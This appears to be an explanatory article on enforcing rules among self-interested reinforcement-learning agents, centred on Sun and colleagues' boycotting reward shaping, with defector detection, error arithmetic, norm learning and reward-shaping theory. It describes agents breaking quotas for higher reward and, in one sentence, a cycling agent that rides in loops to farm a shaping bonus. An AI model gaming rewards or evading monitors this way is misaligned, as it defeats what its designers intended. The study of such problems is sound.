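# Enforcing rules on self-interested learning agents through boycott by compliant agents

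## The problem: rules that a self-interested agent gains by breaking

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. People may want these agents to follow certain rules, such as a limit on how much each may harvest or a duty to give way on the road. Following such a rule often lowers an agent's reward, so an agent that learns only from its own reward will tend to break the rule when no authority can control or fine it. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the compliant agents enforce the rules. They identify the agents that break the rules and act to lower those agents' rewards, in effect boycotting them, until those agents no longer gain by breaking the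 rules.

One test case is a simulated orchard. Five agents move about a grid of 20 by 20 squares and gather apples. A tree dies if the agents take more than five apples from it, and a new one appears somewhere at random. The rule is a quota that forbids agents to collect more than three apples at a time. When all five agents keep the quota, each gathers 984.7 apples on average in an episode of 1,000 steps. When four keep it and the fifth takes up to five apples at a time, the fifth gathers 1,063.3 and the others average 976.0. The agent that breaks the quota thus gathers about 79 more apples, or 8 per cent, and each of the others gathers about 9 fewer.

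Sun and colleagues fixed these roles in advance, so the figures compare what two behaviors yield and do not show an agent choosing between them. Still, an agent that could try both, and was rewarded only for the apples it gathered, would have every reason to settle on the one with the larger harvest. The other four agents' restraint does not discourage this. In a shorter conference version of the work, Sun and colleagues argue that it encourages rule-breaking, because an agent that breaks the rule can collect even more when the others have agreed to hold back.

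The orchard shows why an agent would cheat, but it shows little of the harm cheating can do. Together the five agents gather slightly more apples when one of them cheats (about 4,967 against 4,924), presumably because a new tree replaces each dead one. The harm is clearer in a fishery. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) uses a version of GovSim, a simulated lake that other researchers built to test language models. Five agents share up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent asks for a catch of between 0 and 50 tons, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. From a full lake, a catch of ten tons each is sustainable and yields 120 tons per agent over twelve months. Agents that learned separately from their own catches asked for about 48 tons each, emptied the lake in the first month and ended with 20 tons each. All five were learning at once and had no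 quota to break, so the result shows what happens when no agent has a reason to hold back, not what happens when one agent cheats among four honest ones.

The economic reason is old. As Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) state in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, the agent that takes one more unit keeps the whole gain but bears only its share of the loss. Suppose that an extra ton caught today means three fewer tons for the group later, and that five agents share the loss equally. The agent that takes the ton gains 1 ton and loses 0.6. The group ends up two tons worse off, yet every agent in it has the same incentive to take more.

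Perolat and colleagues also observed this. In their game, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby and never regrow in an area the agents have stripped bare. The stock stayed healthy for roughly the first 900 episodes of training because the agents were still poor at gathering. As they improved, they depleted it, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they moved at random. Stocks recovered later in training, once the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the problem comes from sharing the apples, not from an inability to learn patience.

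### Policies, returns and equilibria

An agent's policy, $\pi_i$, gives the probability of each action for each observation it can make. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode. A Markov game is the standard model of several agents in one changing environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r_i$ for each agent. The next state and each agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. The orchard is a partially observable Markov game, so each agent sees only part of the state.

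The quantity that agent $i$ tries to make large is its expected long-term payoff from a starting state $s_0$:

$$V_i^{\vec{\pi}}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\,\big]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, which depends on the state $s_t$ and on the action $a_t$ that each agent takes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The superscript $\vec{\pi}$ stands for the policies of all the agents together. The same conduct by agent $i$ can therefore be worth much or little depending on how the others behave, and a boycott works entirely through this dependence.

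The agents in the orchard are independent learners. Each runs its own learning algorithm, here a form of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Each treats the other agents as part of the environment, which is awkward because the environment keeps shifting as the others learn. It also means that an agent does not work out why its neighbours act as they do, so a threat affects it only if the threat changes the rewards it collects during training.

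A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. If $f_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $x_i^*$ its strategy and $x_{-i}^*$ the strategies of everyone else, then for every agent $i$ and every alternative $x_i$:

$$f_i(x_i^*,x_{-i}^*)\ \geq\ f_i(x_i,x_{-i}^*)$$

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0. A player receives more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Their independent Q-learners learned to defect every time, and each received 1 a round instead of the 3 they would have received by both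 cooperating.

### The formal problem

Regulation Enforcement is Sun and colleagues' name for the task of making compliance benefit the agent in such a setting. In their usage, an agent can break a regulation, such as the quota in the orchard, but not a constraint. In a constrained Markov decision process, a standard single-agent model, the limit is part of the optimisation problem, and a policy that exceeds it does not count as a solution.

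The regulations divide the set $\Pi$ of all possible policies into two subsets. $\Pi^C$ contains the policies that follow every regulation, and $\Pi^D$ contains those that break at least one. An agent whose policy lies in $\Pi^C$ is compliant, and an agent whose policy lies in $\Pi^D$ is a defector. The label does not depend on how often or how severely an agent breaks the regulations, so an agent that once took four apples is a defector just like one that always takes five. The formulation also assumes that at least $M$ per cent of the agents comply. In the experiments $M = 80$, so a population of five can include at most one defector.

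Let $\pi_j^C$ and $\pi_j^D$ be the policies that agent $j$ ends up with as a compliant agent and as a defector. The problem exists when at least one agent is tempted:

$$\exists j:\quad V_j^{(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_j^C,\dots,\pi_n)}(s_0)\ <\ V_j^{(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_j^D,\dots,\pi_n)}(s_0)$$

A solution to it leaves no agent tempted:

$$\forall j:\quad V_j^{(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_j^C,\dots,\pi_n)}(s_0)\ \geq\ V_j^{(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_j^D,\dots,\pi_n)}(s_0)$$

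The goal is the negation of the temptation condition. Nobody can edit the defector's policy, but its return depends on the policies of the compliant agents, so they have to change their own. In the orchard, the temptation condition holds because an agent harvests 984.7 apples an episode by complying and 1,063.3 by defecting. To meet the goal, the four compliant agents must reduce the defector's harvest by at least 78.6 apples an episode.

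The same problem has a simpler form as a one-shot game. Give each agent $i$ just two strategies, comply ($C_i$) and defect ($D_i$), and let $x_{-i}$ be the choices of the others, with at least $M$ per cent of all agents complying. The temptation and the goal then become:

$$\exists i:\ f_i(C_i,x_{-i})<f_i(D_i,x_{-i})\qquad\qquad \forall i:\ f_i(C_i,x_{-i})\geq f_i(D_i,x_{-i})$$

When all other agents comply, the goal is exactly the condition for universal compliance to be a Nash equilibrium. The inequality allows ties, so an agent that would do equally well by complying or defecting may still defect. The goal applies only where most agents already comply, so universal defection may also be an equilibrium.

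The two-strategy form also hides something. $D_i$ looks like a single option, but $\Pi^D$ is an enormous set, and the experiments compare compliance with the one defecting policy that training happened to produce. A sturdier guarantee would compare it with the best policy in the whole set:

$$V_j^{(\dots,\pi_j^C,\dots)}(s_0)\ \geq\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi^D}V_j^{(\dots,\pi,\dots)}(s_0)$$

A handful of training runs cannot establish that. An agent that found a way around the boycott would still meet the definition of a defector.

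### Rules on behaviour and rules on reward

Some regulations concern what an agent does. Sun and colleagues give the example of stopping at a red light, which they write as $\pi(\text{red light})=\text{stop}$. The apple quota is also of this type, and anyone who can count an agent's apples can check whether it complies.

Other regulations concern what an agent optimises. The example comes from an earlier paper by the same four researchers. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, wanted to stop fast or strong agents from taking nearly everything and leaving weaker ones to starve. Their device borrows from diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that each further unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. The agent learns from a "mental reward" $R'$ that differs from the reward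 $R$ it really obtains:

$$R'(s_t,a_t,I_t)=R(s_t,a_t)\times F(I_t),\qquad I_t=\sum_{i=1}^{W}R(s_{t-i},a_{t-i})$$

$I_t$ is the total the agent has obtained over the last $W$ steps, and $F$ shrinks the current reward as that total rises. $F$ can be a smooth exponential decline, $e^{-I_t/\tau}$, or a step, where rewards count in full while the total is below a threshold $\tau$ and count for nothing otherwise. The 2018 paper recommends the step because it tolerates a wider range of thresholds. A stronger agent should still end up with more, since the aim was never an equal split.

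In their 2019 work on enforcement, the researchers made a harsher form of this device a rule that every agent must adopt. An agent's mental reward equals its true reward unless it has picked more than 2 apples over the last three steps, in which case it is −1. For example, an agent that picks one apple at each of three successive steps gets a mental reward of −1 at the fourth step, whatever it does. If it picks nothing at that step, its recent total falls to 2 and it can be rewarded for apples again, so an agent trained on this reward learns to pause.

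A strong agent has good reason to avoid training on the rule. In the second orchard experiment, a strong agent gathers five apples in one step, while a weaker one needs two steps. When everyone follows the rule, the strong agent collects 887.2 apples an episode. If it alone ignores the rule, it collects 1,110.0, a gain of 25 per cent, which gives it a much stronger incentive to break this rule than the quota. The weaker agents are barely affected, as their average falls from 796.2 to 795.5. A rule can thus meet the formal conditions for needing enforcement while doing very little for the agents it is meant to protect.

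Rules on reward also fit the formalism less well. $\Pi^C$ is a set of policies, or ways of behaving, whereas the diminishing-reward rule concerns the objective an agent trains on. Two agents could train on different objectives and learn the same behaviour. Other agents see only that behaviour and the apples it brings in, so they have to infer a breach from a pattern over time. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to do this.

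### Why barriers and fines are unavailable

The field of normative multi-agent systems studies rules that agents can break. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes norms as soft constraints, meaning that agents decide whether to follow them and the system has to deal with agents that do not. The field has two standard ways of doing so.

Regimentation makes a violation impossible, for example by closing a road to enforce a ban on driving down it. *Governing Governance* (2017) notes that this requires someone who can program the agent directly or put up a physical barrier. That requirement isn't met when agents belong to different owners and each makes its own decisions, because nobody has access to all of their designs. Regimentation also rules out sensible exceptions, such as breaking the speed limit in an emergency, and *Reasoning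 about Norms Revision* (2018) adds that it takes away autonomy.

Sanctions leave the violation possible but penalize it, typically with a fine. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of more than 2 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did. But somebody has to notice the breach and collect the fine. Boella and colleagues give police agents in an electronic institution as an example. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes enforcement by a single central authority from a "social" approach in which some agents are specially equipped to enforce norms on the rest. Sun and colleagues assume neither a central authority nor special enforcers. Their compliant agents are ordinary participants with the same actions as everybody else, and they can hurt a defector only through what they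 do in the orchard, for instance by getting to the apples first.

Recent simulations with language-model agents often include a built-in way to enforce rules, which is missing here. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a fishery write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. These programs can penalise excessive catches or remove a member from the group. The fishing environment in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) keeps a list of banned agents.

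International whaling shows what can happen among humans without such machinery. The Soviet Union signed the 1946 whaling convention, which Sun and colleagues mention as an example of a harvest rule. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet illegal whaling*, estimate that Soviet fleets nevertheless killed about 180,000 whales illegally. In the Antarctic, the fleets reported 185,778 whales but took at least 338,336. In a later article, Ivashchenko et al. trace the high catches to annual production targets that the fleets had to meet or exceed, much like an agent with a single number to maximise. Illegal catches continued after 1972 even with international observers aboard the factory ships.

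### What "self-enforcing" has to mean

If no outside party can compel compliance, the rule has to hold because each agent does better by keeping it. Economists have a precise term for this. A self-enforcing agreement, as Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, defines it, stays in force only as long as each party believes itself better off continuing than ending it. No third party judges whether a violation has occurred. Each side weighs the gain from a violation against the future benefits it would lose if the other side found out and walked away. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the insight that the equilibrium points of a game can be seen as self-enforcing agreements, and in that sense the goal condition of Regulation Enforcement asks for a self-enforcing rule. (Yan and colleagues use "self-enforcement" differently, for agents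 that police their own conduct.)

Treaties between states face the same difficulty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty. A text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gives an example of his in which ten identical countries share a polluted resource. Full cooperation would bring them a total benefit of 200,000, compared with 38,000 under no agreement. The largest treaty that is stable has three members and brings 57,200. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out.

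In a large group, the punishment for leaving this treaty is believable but too small to deter anyone. When a member leaves, the remaining members cut back their own efforts only as far as suits their joint interest, which one departure changes very little. Sun and colleagues' compliant agents are not limited in this way, because the boycott changes what they optimise. A defector's gains count against their own reward, so they will give up apples of their own to reduce those gains.

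## How defectors are detected

Before the compliant agents can count a defector's gains against their own reward, they have to know which agent is the defector. Sun and colleagues leave this to a detector, a rule or trained classifier that examines one agent's record and labels the agent. The record, $\vec{A}_{i,t}$, is the sequence of actions that agent $i$ has taken up to step $t$, or of rewards it has collected, or both. The output is 1 or 0:

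$$\mathcal{D}(\vec{A}_{i,t},\theta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it classifies agent } i \text{ as a defector}\\ 0 & \text{if it classifies agent } i \text{ as compliant}\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the classifier's trainable parameters. The compliant agents receive the labels along with their ordinary observations and act on both.

An agent breaks the rule to collect more, so its actions or rewards should reveal the defection if someone can observe them. Sun and colleagues assume that agents sharing a resource can observe how much of it each of them takes. This assumption is stronger than it looks, and it is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which describes agents that know neither the states nor the actions of the others. In a real fishery, a defector may hide the size of its catch, as the Soviet whaling fleets did.

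The compliant agents could share one centrally trained detector, or each could train its own. Sun and colleagues compare a shared detector to surveillance cameras and individual detectors to moral conscience. They use a shared detector in their experiments for simplicity. With separate detectors, the agents could disagree about who is a defector, and a defector might then face a boycott from only part of the group.

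### Visible and hidden violations

The apple quota needs only one detection rule, which classifies any agent that takes more than three apples at a time as a defector. This rule is 100 per cent accurate, both with five agents and in a later experiment with ten, because the test for a violation is the same as its definition. The quota experiments therefore measure how well a boycott works when everyone knows for certain who the defector is.

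The diminishing-reward rule is harder to police because nobody else can see the mental reward an agent trains on. Compliant agents should learn to pause between apples, but a single step is weak evidence of whether an agent complies. A defector also pauses when no tree is in reach, and an imperfectly trained compliant agent may sometimes pick too quickly.

To train a classifier that detects defectors from a run of steps, Sun and colleagues recorded 10,000 trajectories from trained agents, half from agents that obeyed the rule and half from agents that did not, and reduced each trajectory to its sequence of rewards. They trained a four-layer neural network on a random 80 per cent of the trajectories for 100 passes and tested it on the rest. The network distinguished the two groups with high accuracy, and its accuracy was higher on longer sequences.

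The test shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces in an agent's harvest. It is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a new defector, because the held-out trajectories came from the same pool of agents as the rest, so the network was never tested on an unfamiliar way of breaking the rule. The only defector in this experiment is the strong agent, and Sun and colleagues do not say whether the obeying half of the data included strong agents. If it did not, the network could have scored well just by recognising strength, and it would then wrongly flag a strong agent that kept the rule.

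### How errors weaken deterrence

Sun and colleagues list the effect of detection errors among their open questions. A simple calculation gives a first answer. Suppose that, when nobody boycotts it, an agent earns a return of $c$ by complying and $c+g$ by defecting. A boycott costs its target $L$. The detector labels a defector correctly with probability $p$, and it raises a false alarm about a compliant agent with probability $q$. The average returns are then:

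$$\text{comply: } c-qL\qquad\qquad \text{defect: } c+g-pL$$

Compliance pays when the return from complying is at least as large as the return from defecting, which simplifies to:

$$(p-q)\,L\ \geq\ g$$

With a perfect detector ($p=1$, $q=0$), the boycott only has to take away as much as the defector gained by breaking the rule. A rise in false alarms weakens deterrence exactly as much as an equal rise in missed defectors, because an agent that may be boycotted anyway has less to lose by defecting. If $p=q$, the labels carry no information, so no boycott will deter anyone, however severe.

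In the quota experiment, an agent gains about 80 apples an episode by defecting. When the compliant agents gave the defector's rewards as much weight as their own (a boycotting ratio of 1), its harvest fell by about 170 apples, from 1,063.3 to 891.7. To deter defection, $p-q$ must therefore reach 80/170, or about 0.47. A detector that catches 60 per cent of defectors ($p$) and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of compliant agents ($q$) is just good enough, since defecting then adds 0.5 × 170 = 85 apples to an agent's expected loss. If it wrongly accuses 20 per cent, the added loss is only 68 apples, so an agent again gains more by defecting than it expects to lose.

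The diminishing-reward rule needs a much more accurate detector than the quota. The strong agent gains about 223 apples by defecting and loses about 240 to a boycott with a ratio of 1.5, so $p-q$ must reach 0.93. On a test set made up half of defectors and half of compliant agents, accuracy is the average of $p$ and $1-q$, so $p-q$ is twice the accuracy minus one. A detector would therefore need an accuracy of about 74 per cent for the quota and about 96 per cent for the diminishing-reward rule, which is also harder to check. A heavier boycott barely helps, because at a ratio of 2 the strong agent loses about 250 apples and $p-q$ must still reach 0.89.

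Longer sequences make the detector more accurate, but the defector can harvest without being boycotted until the detector has enough data. If gains and losses build up evenly over the 1,000 steps of an episode and there are no false alarms, a boycott of the strong agent has to begin within about the first 70 steps to remove its gain. Under the quota, the boycott could begin after step 500 and still remove the gain.

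These figures are rough. The condition assumes that each agent keeps one label for a whole episode, although a detector can revise its labels as the record grows. It also assumes that the losses measured in the experiments are those under correct labels, and that a boycott hurts a compliant agent as much as a defector. If the losses differ, the condition becomes $pL_D-qL_C\geq g$, where $L_D$ is the defector's loss and $L_C$ the compliant agent's. It ignores cases where several agents are labelled defectors at once and the boycotters must divide their efforts. It also holds $p$ fixed, whereas a defector might break the rule less often or less openly to avoid detection.

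False alarms also make up a larger share of detections as deterrence succeeds. If every agent complies, every agent the detector labels a defector is innocent. With five compliant agents, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per episode, about 23 per cent of episodes would contain at least one mistaken boycott.

### The cost of watching

The agents in the orchard give up nothing to run the shared detector. Where monitoring takes effort, a self-interested agent may skip it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) analyses agents that submit posts and can check one another's. A good post is worth 1 to its author. A bad post is worth $\kappa > 1$, unless a monitor catches and discards it, in which case it is worth nothing. If nobody submitted bad posts, a monitor would skip the checking and claim to have found no violations, but then agents would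 gain more by submitting bad posts than good ones.

Random checks can remove the incentive to write bad posts. If a post escapes checking with probability $1/\kappa$, a bad post is worth $\kappa\times 1/\kappa=1$ on average, the same as a good one. For $\kappa=2$, this requires checking half of all posts. So $p$ depends on how much checking the agents are willing to do as well as on how good the classifier is. Relying on volunteers may keep $p$ low. In the setting of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, reports from other agents are sparse, so many violations could go unreported, and an agent may have a motive to report a rival falsely.

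### Learning the rule from other agents' sanctions

Both of Sun and colleagues' detectors depend on someone who already knows the rule, whether to write down the quota or to sort the 10,000 trajectories into obedient and disobedient. Agents that enter a shared environment without such help may still be able to see who punishes whom. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses that a sanction rewards or punishes its target and also signals to everyone who sees or hears about it what the group expects.

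Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used such signals as training data. Their agents can zap one another with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, its decision enters a public record, together with what it saw just beforehand. A zap counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Each agent trains its own classifier, $\Psi$, on this common record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. It then receives an extra reward, $\Omega$, for punishing in line with the prediction:

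$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi\geq 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so an agent lost more by punishing against the group's view than it gained by punishing in line with it. A violation is whatever the group has tended to punish, and nobody gives the agents a separate definition.

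Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two games in which the agents have to agree on a project as well as share the work. In the first, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. In the second, there are two types of pollution, and the agents do best if they all clean up the same type. An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned and tends to turn grey if it eats without working, so the others can see who is contributing. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps removes the target for another 25 and deducts 10 points from its score.

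Over 20 training runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, groups with the classifier collected more on average than groups without it, even after subtracting the penalties. In the berry game, the leading colour came to fill more than half of the sites on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the groups improved because agents changed whom they punished, not because they punished less.

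The classifiers learned quickly. In a trial run, their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on punished and unpunished cases, passed 90 per cent. Vinitsky and colleagues used that point to decide when to stop training them (after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game). By the arithmetic above, 90 per cent corresponds to a $p-q$ of 0.8. But the figure measures how well a classifier predicts the group's sanctions, which may be misguided. In some runs, for example, the agents settled on blue berries, which none of them preferred.

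Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers. When the classifiers in the cleaning game kept learning, the group's total return rose quickly at first and then fell. They could not establish the cause, but they suggest that successful enforcement may deprive a classifier of examples. Once the agents give up a behaviour, nobody punishes it any more, so the classifier may stop labelling it as disapproved, and the behaviour can return. A detector for a boycott would have the same problem if it kept learning after most defectors had reformed. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than agents with access to a public record of every sanction.

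With this approach, agents do not need to see one another's rewards, which their owners may want to keep private. But each classifier uses only a single image, so it needs a visible cue such as the change of colour. It would miss a breach of the diminishing-reward rule, which becomes visible only over several steps, unless something in the environment marked the agent responsible.

### Practice at enforcement, and pointless rules

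If agents need violations to learn from, adding rules could provide more of them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether even a pointless rule could help. In each episode, eight agents from a population of 12 forage for berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 berry types is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, any more berries it eats are worth only 1 point, and the delay makes it hard to learn which berry was to blame.

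Some populations had no rules. In others, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed colour in the view of the other agents but not in its own. A third group had this taboo and an identical one on a harmless berry. The colour change made detection automatic and error-free, so the agents had to learn only how to respond. An agent that used a punishing beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

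The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the useful taboo, and the group's total return was higher despite the reward lost to punishment. Adding the pointless taboo raised the total further, but only for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations that had both taboos with 15 that had only the useful one. Returns were significantly higher with both taboos in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the difference in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

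The order in which the agents learned suggests why. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then became better at punishing marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. With two taboos, there were more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but agents must learn to avoid each berry separately. Tests on individual agents fit this account. When Köster and colleagues put each agent in a room with only one object, those trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish a marked player and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry.

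Early punishment was also linked to later compliance across populations, though less consistently. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth (correlation −0.79). Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant.

The finding only partly applies to a boycott. Köster and colleagues point out that they supplied both the classification of berries and a large reward for punishing, so their experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce rules but not why they would want to. The compliant agents in the orchard get no reward for obstructing defectors, and they lose apples by doing it. They also train with a defector present throughout, so an extra rule would probably give them little additional practice.

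### Unfamiliar rules and language models

The agents in these experiments needed many millions of training steps. Agents built on language models start with far more general knowledge, but they still have trouble working out an unfamiliar rule from what others do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed a newcomer among scripted agents in grid worlds such as a café or a clothing store. Each group followed one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, and a red X appeared on any agent that broke the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

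Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 55.3 per cent of test episodes in the familiar layout. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 per cent, but in 90.7 per cent when Li and colleagues told it the rule, so most of its failures came from not inferring the rule. The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they observed compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol incorrectly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed other agents coming too close 173 times without a penalty, but revised its guess only after it was penalised itself.

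An agent that learns in this way may have to be boycotted itself before it complies, because it learns little from seeing another agent boycotted. Training on the task has so far done little to change this. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, its success rate on new rules rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent at best, but it still made almost no use of other agents' behaviour.

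## How a boycott is written into an agent's reward

A label does nothing by itself. An agent that learns only from the apples it picks has no reason to go out of its way when it finds out that a neighbour is a defector. Sun and colleagues supply a reason by training the compliant agents on a mental reward, $R'_i$, that drops whenever a defector gains something:

$$R'_i(s_t,a_t)=R_i(s_t,a_t)-B\times\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{D}_t(j)\,R_j(s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{D}_t(j)}$$

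$R_i(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward agent $i$ actually collects at step $t$, which in the orchard is a number of apples. $\mathcal{D}_t(j)$ is the detector's current label for agent $j$, 1 for a defector and 0 for a compliant agent. Each agent's reward is multiplied by its label, so the upper sum is the total that the flagged agents collect at that step. The lower sum counts the flagged agents, so the fraction is their average reward. The boycotting ratio, $B$, sets how much this average weighs against the agent's own apples. At $B=0$, only the agent's own apples count.

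Suppose that $B=1$ and the detector has flagged one agent as a defector. If a compliant agent picks two apples while the defector picks five, its mental reward is $2-5=-3$. If it picks only one apple and the defector picks none, its mental reward rises to $1$, even though it has fewer apples.

As long as the labels stay the same, these penalties add up over time to give a compliant agent a long-term payoff of $V_i-B\,\bar{V}_D$, where $\bar{V}_D$ is the average payoff of the flagged agents. At $B=1$ with a single defector, the agent maximises its lead over the defector. The larger $B$ is, the less its own harvest matters. Researchers later used a similar objective in the board game Diplomacy. The defector is still rewarded only for its own apples, so the boycott affects it only by reducing its harvest.

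If the detector flags nobody, the formula divides zero by zero. The natural convention is to set the penalty to zero in that case, for example by replacing the denominator with 1 whenever it would be 0. This case matters because the boycott is meant to bring about universal compliance.

The sums run over all $N$ agents, including agent $i$ itself, so the boycott also penalizes a compliant agent for its own reward if the detector flags it by mistake. If agent $i$ is the only one flagged, its mental reward is $(1-B)R_i$. At $B=1$ it gains nothing from picking apples, and at $B=2$ it loses a point for every apple it picks, so with further training it would learn to stop harvesting. Leaving agent $i$ out of its own sums would prevent this.

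The penalty also covers everything a defector collects, not only what it takes beyond the quota, so a compliant agent gains from obstructing the defector's lawful harvest too. A milder boycott would deter less, because if the compliant agents took away only the excess apples, a defector would at worst do as well as a compliant agent.

### Why ordinary reward shaping would not work

Sun and colleagues call their scheme Boycotting Reward Shaping, after a standard technique with nearly the opposite purpose. Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards during training so that it learns faster. A football-playing agent rewarded only for scoring has little to learn from for most of the match, so a programmer might add a small bonus for moving the ball forward. Such bonuses can backfire. One agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in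 a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the difference:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

An agent that rides away from the goal now loses what it gained by riding towards it. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

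$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's payoff shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy the most rewarding one, unless the programmer knows more about the environment.

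*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extended the result to games with several players. If every player's bonus is a difference in potential, the modified game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. Bonuses of any other form change the equilibria in some games.

The boycott penalty does not have the potential form, because it depends on what the defectors collect at each step and nothing later refunds it. A potential-based penalty could not enforce the quota. By Lu and colleagues' result, it would leave the orchard's equilibria unchanged, so an agent that gained by breaking the quota would still gain. A boycott works only if the compliant agents do things that an ordinary harvester would not. Without the potential form, however, no theorem guarantees what they will learn to do instead, so only training can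 show whether a given $B$ produces a useful boycott.

### When an agent will contest an apple

A small example shows what the new reward encourages. A compliant agent can pick a free apple, in which case the defector picks another one. Alternatively, it can go for the defector's apple, with a 0.6 chance of getting there first. Whoever loses that race gets nothing. With one flagged agent, the expected mental rewards are:

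$$\text{free apple: } 1-B\qquad\qquad \text{contest: } 0.6-0.4B$$

An ordinary harvester takes the free apple. Contesting becomes the better choice when $0.6-0.4B>1-B$, which means when $B>2/3$.

Now suppose that the detector has flagged two agents, and that the second one's harvest is the same whatever the compliant agent does. Because the penalty is an average, the first defector's apple counts only half as much:

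$$\text{free apple: } 1-\tfrac{B}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{contest: } 0.6-0.2B$$

Contesting is now the better choice only when $B>4/3$. At $B=1$, a compliant agent would therefore obstruct a lone defector but stop obstructing it once a second agent started breaking the rule.

More generally, let $p$ be the chance of winning the race and $k$ the number of flagged agents. By contesting, the compliant agent gives up $1-p$ apples on average and costs the defector $p$ apples. It gains from doing so when

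$$B>\frac{k(1-p)}{p}$$

$B/k$ is the most apples the agent will give up to make one defector lose one apple. It will contest when its chance of success exceeds the threshold in the table.

| Boycotting ratio | One flagged agent | Two flagged agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 50% |

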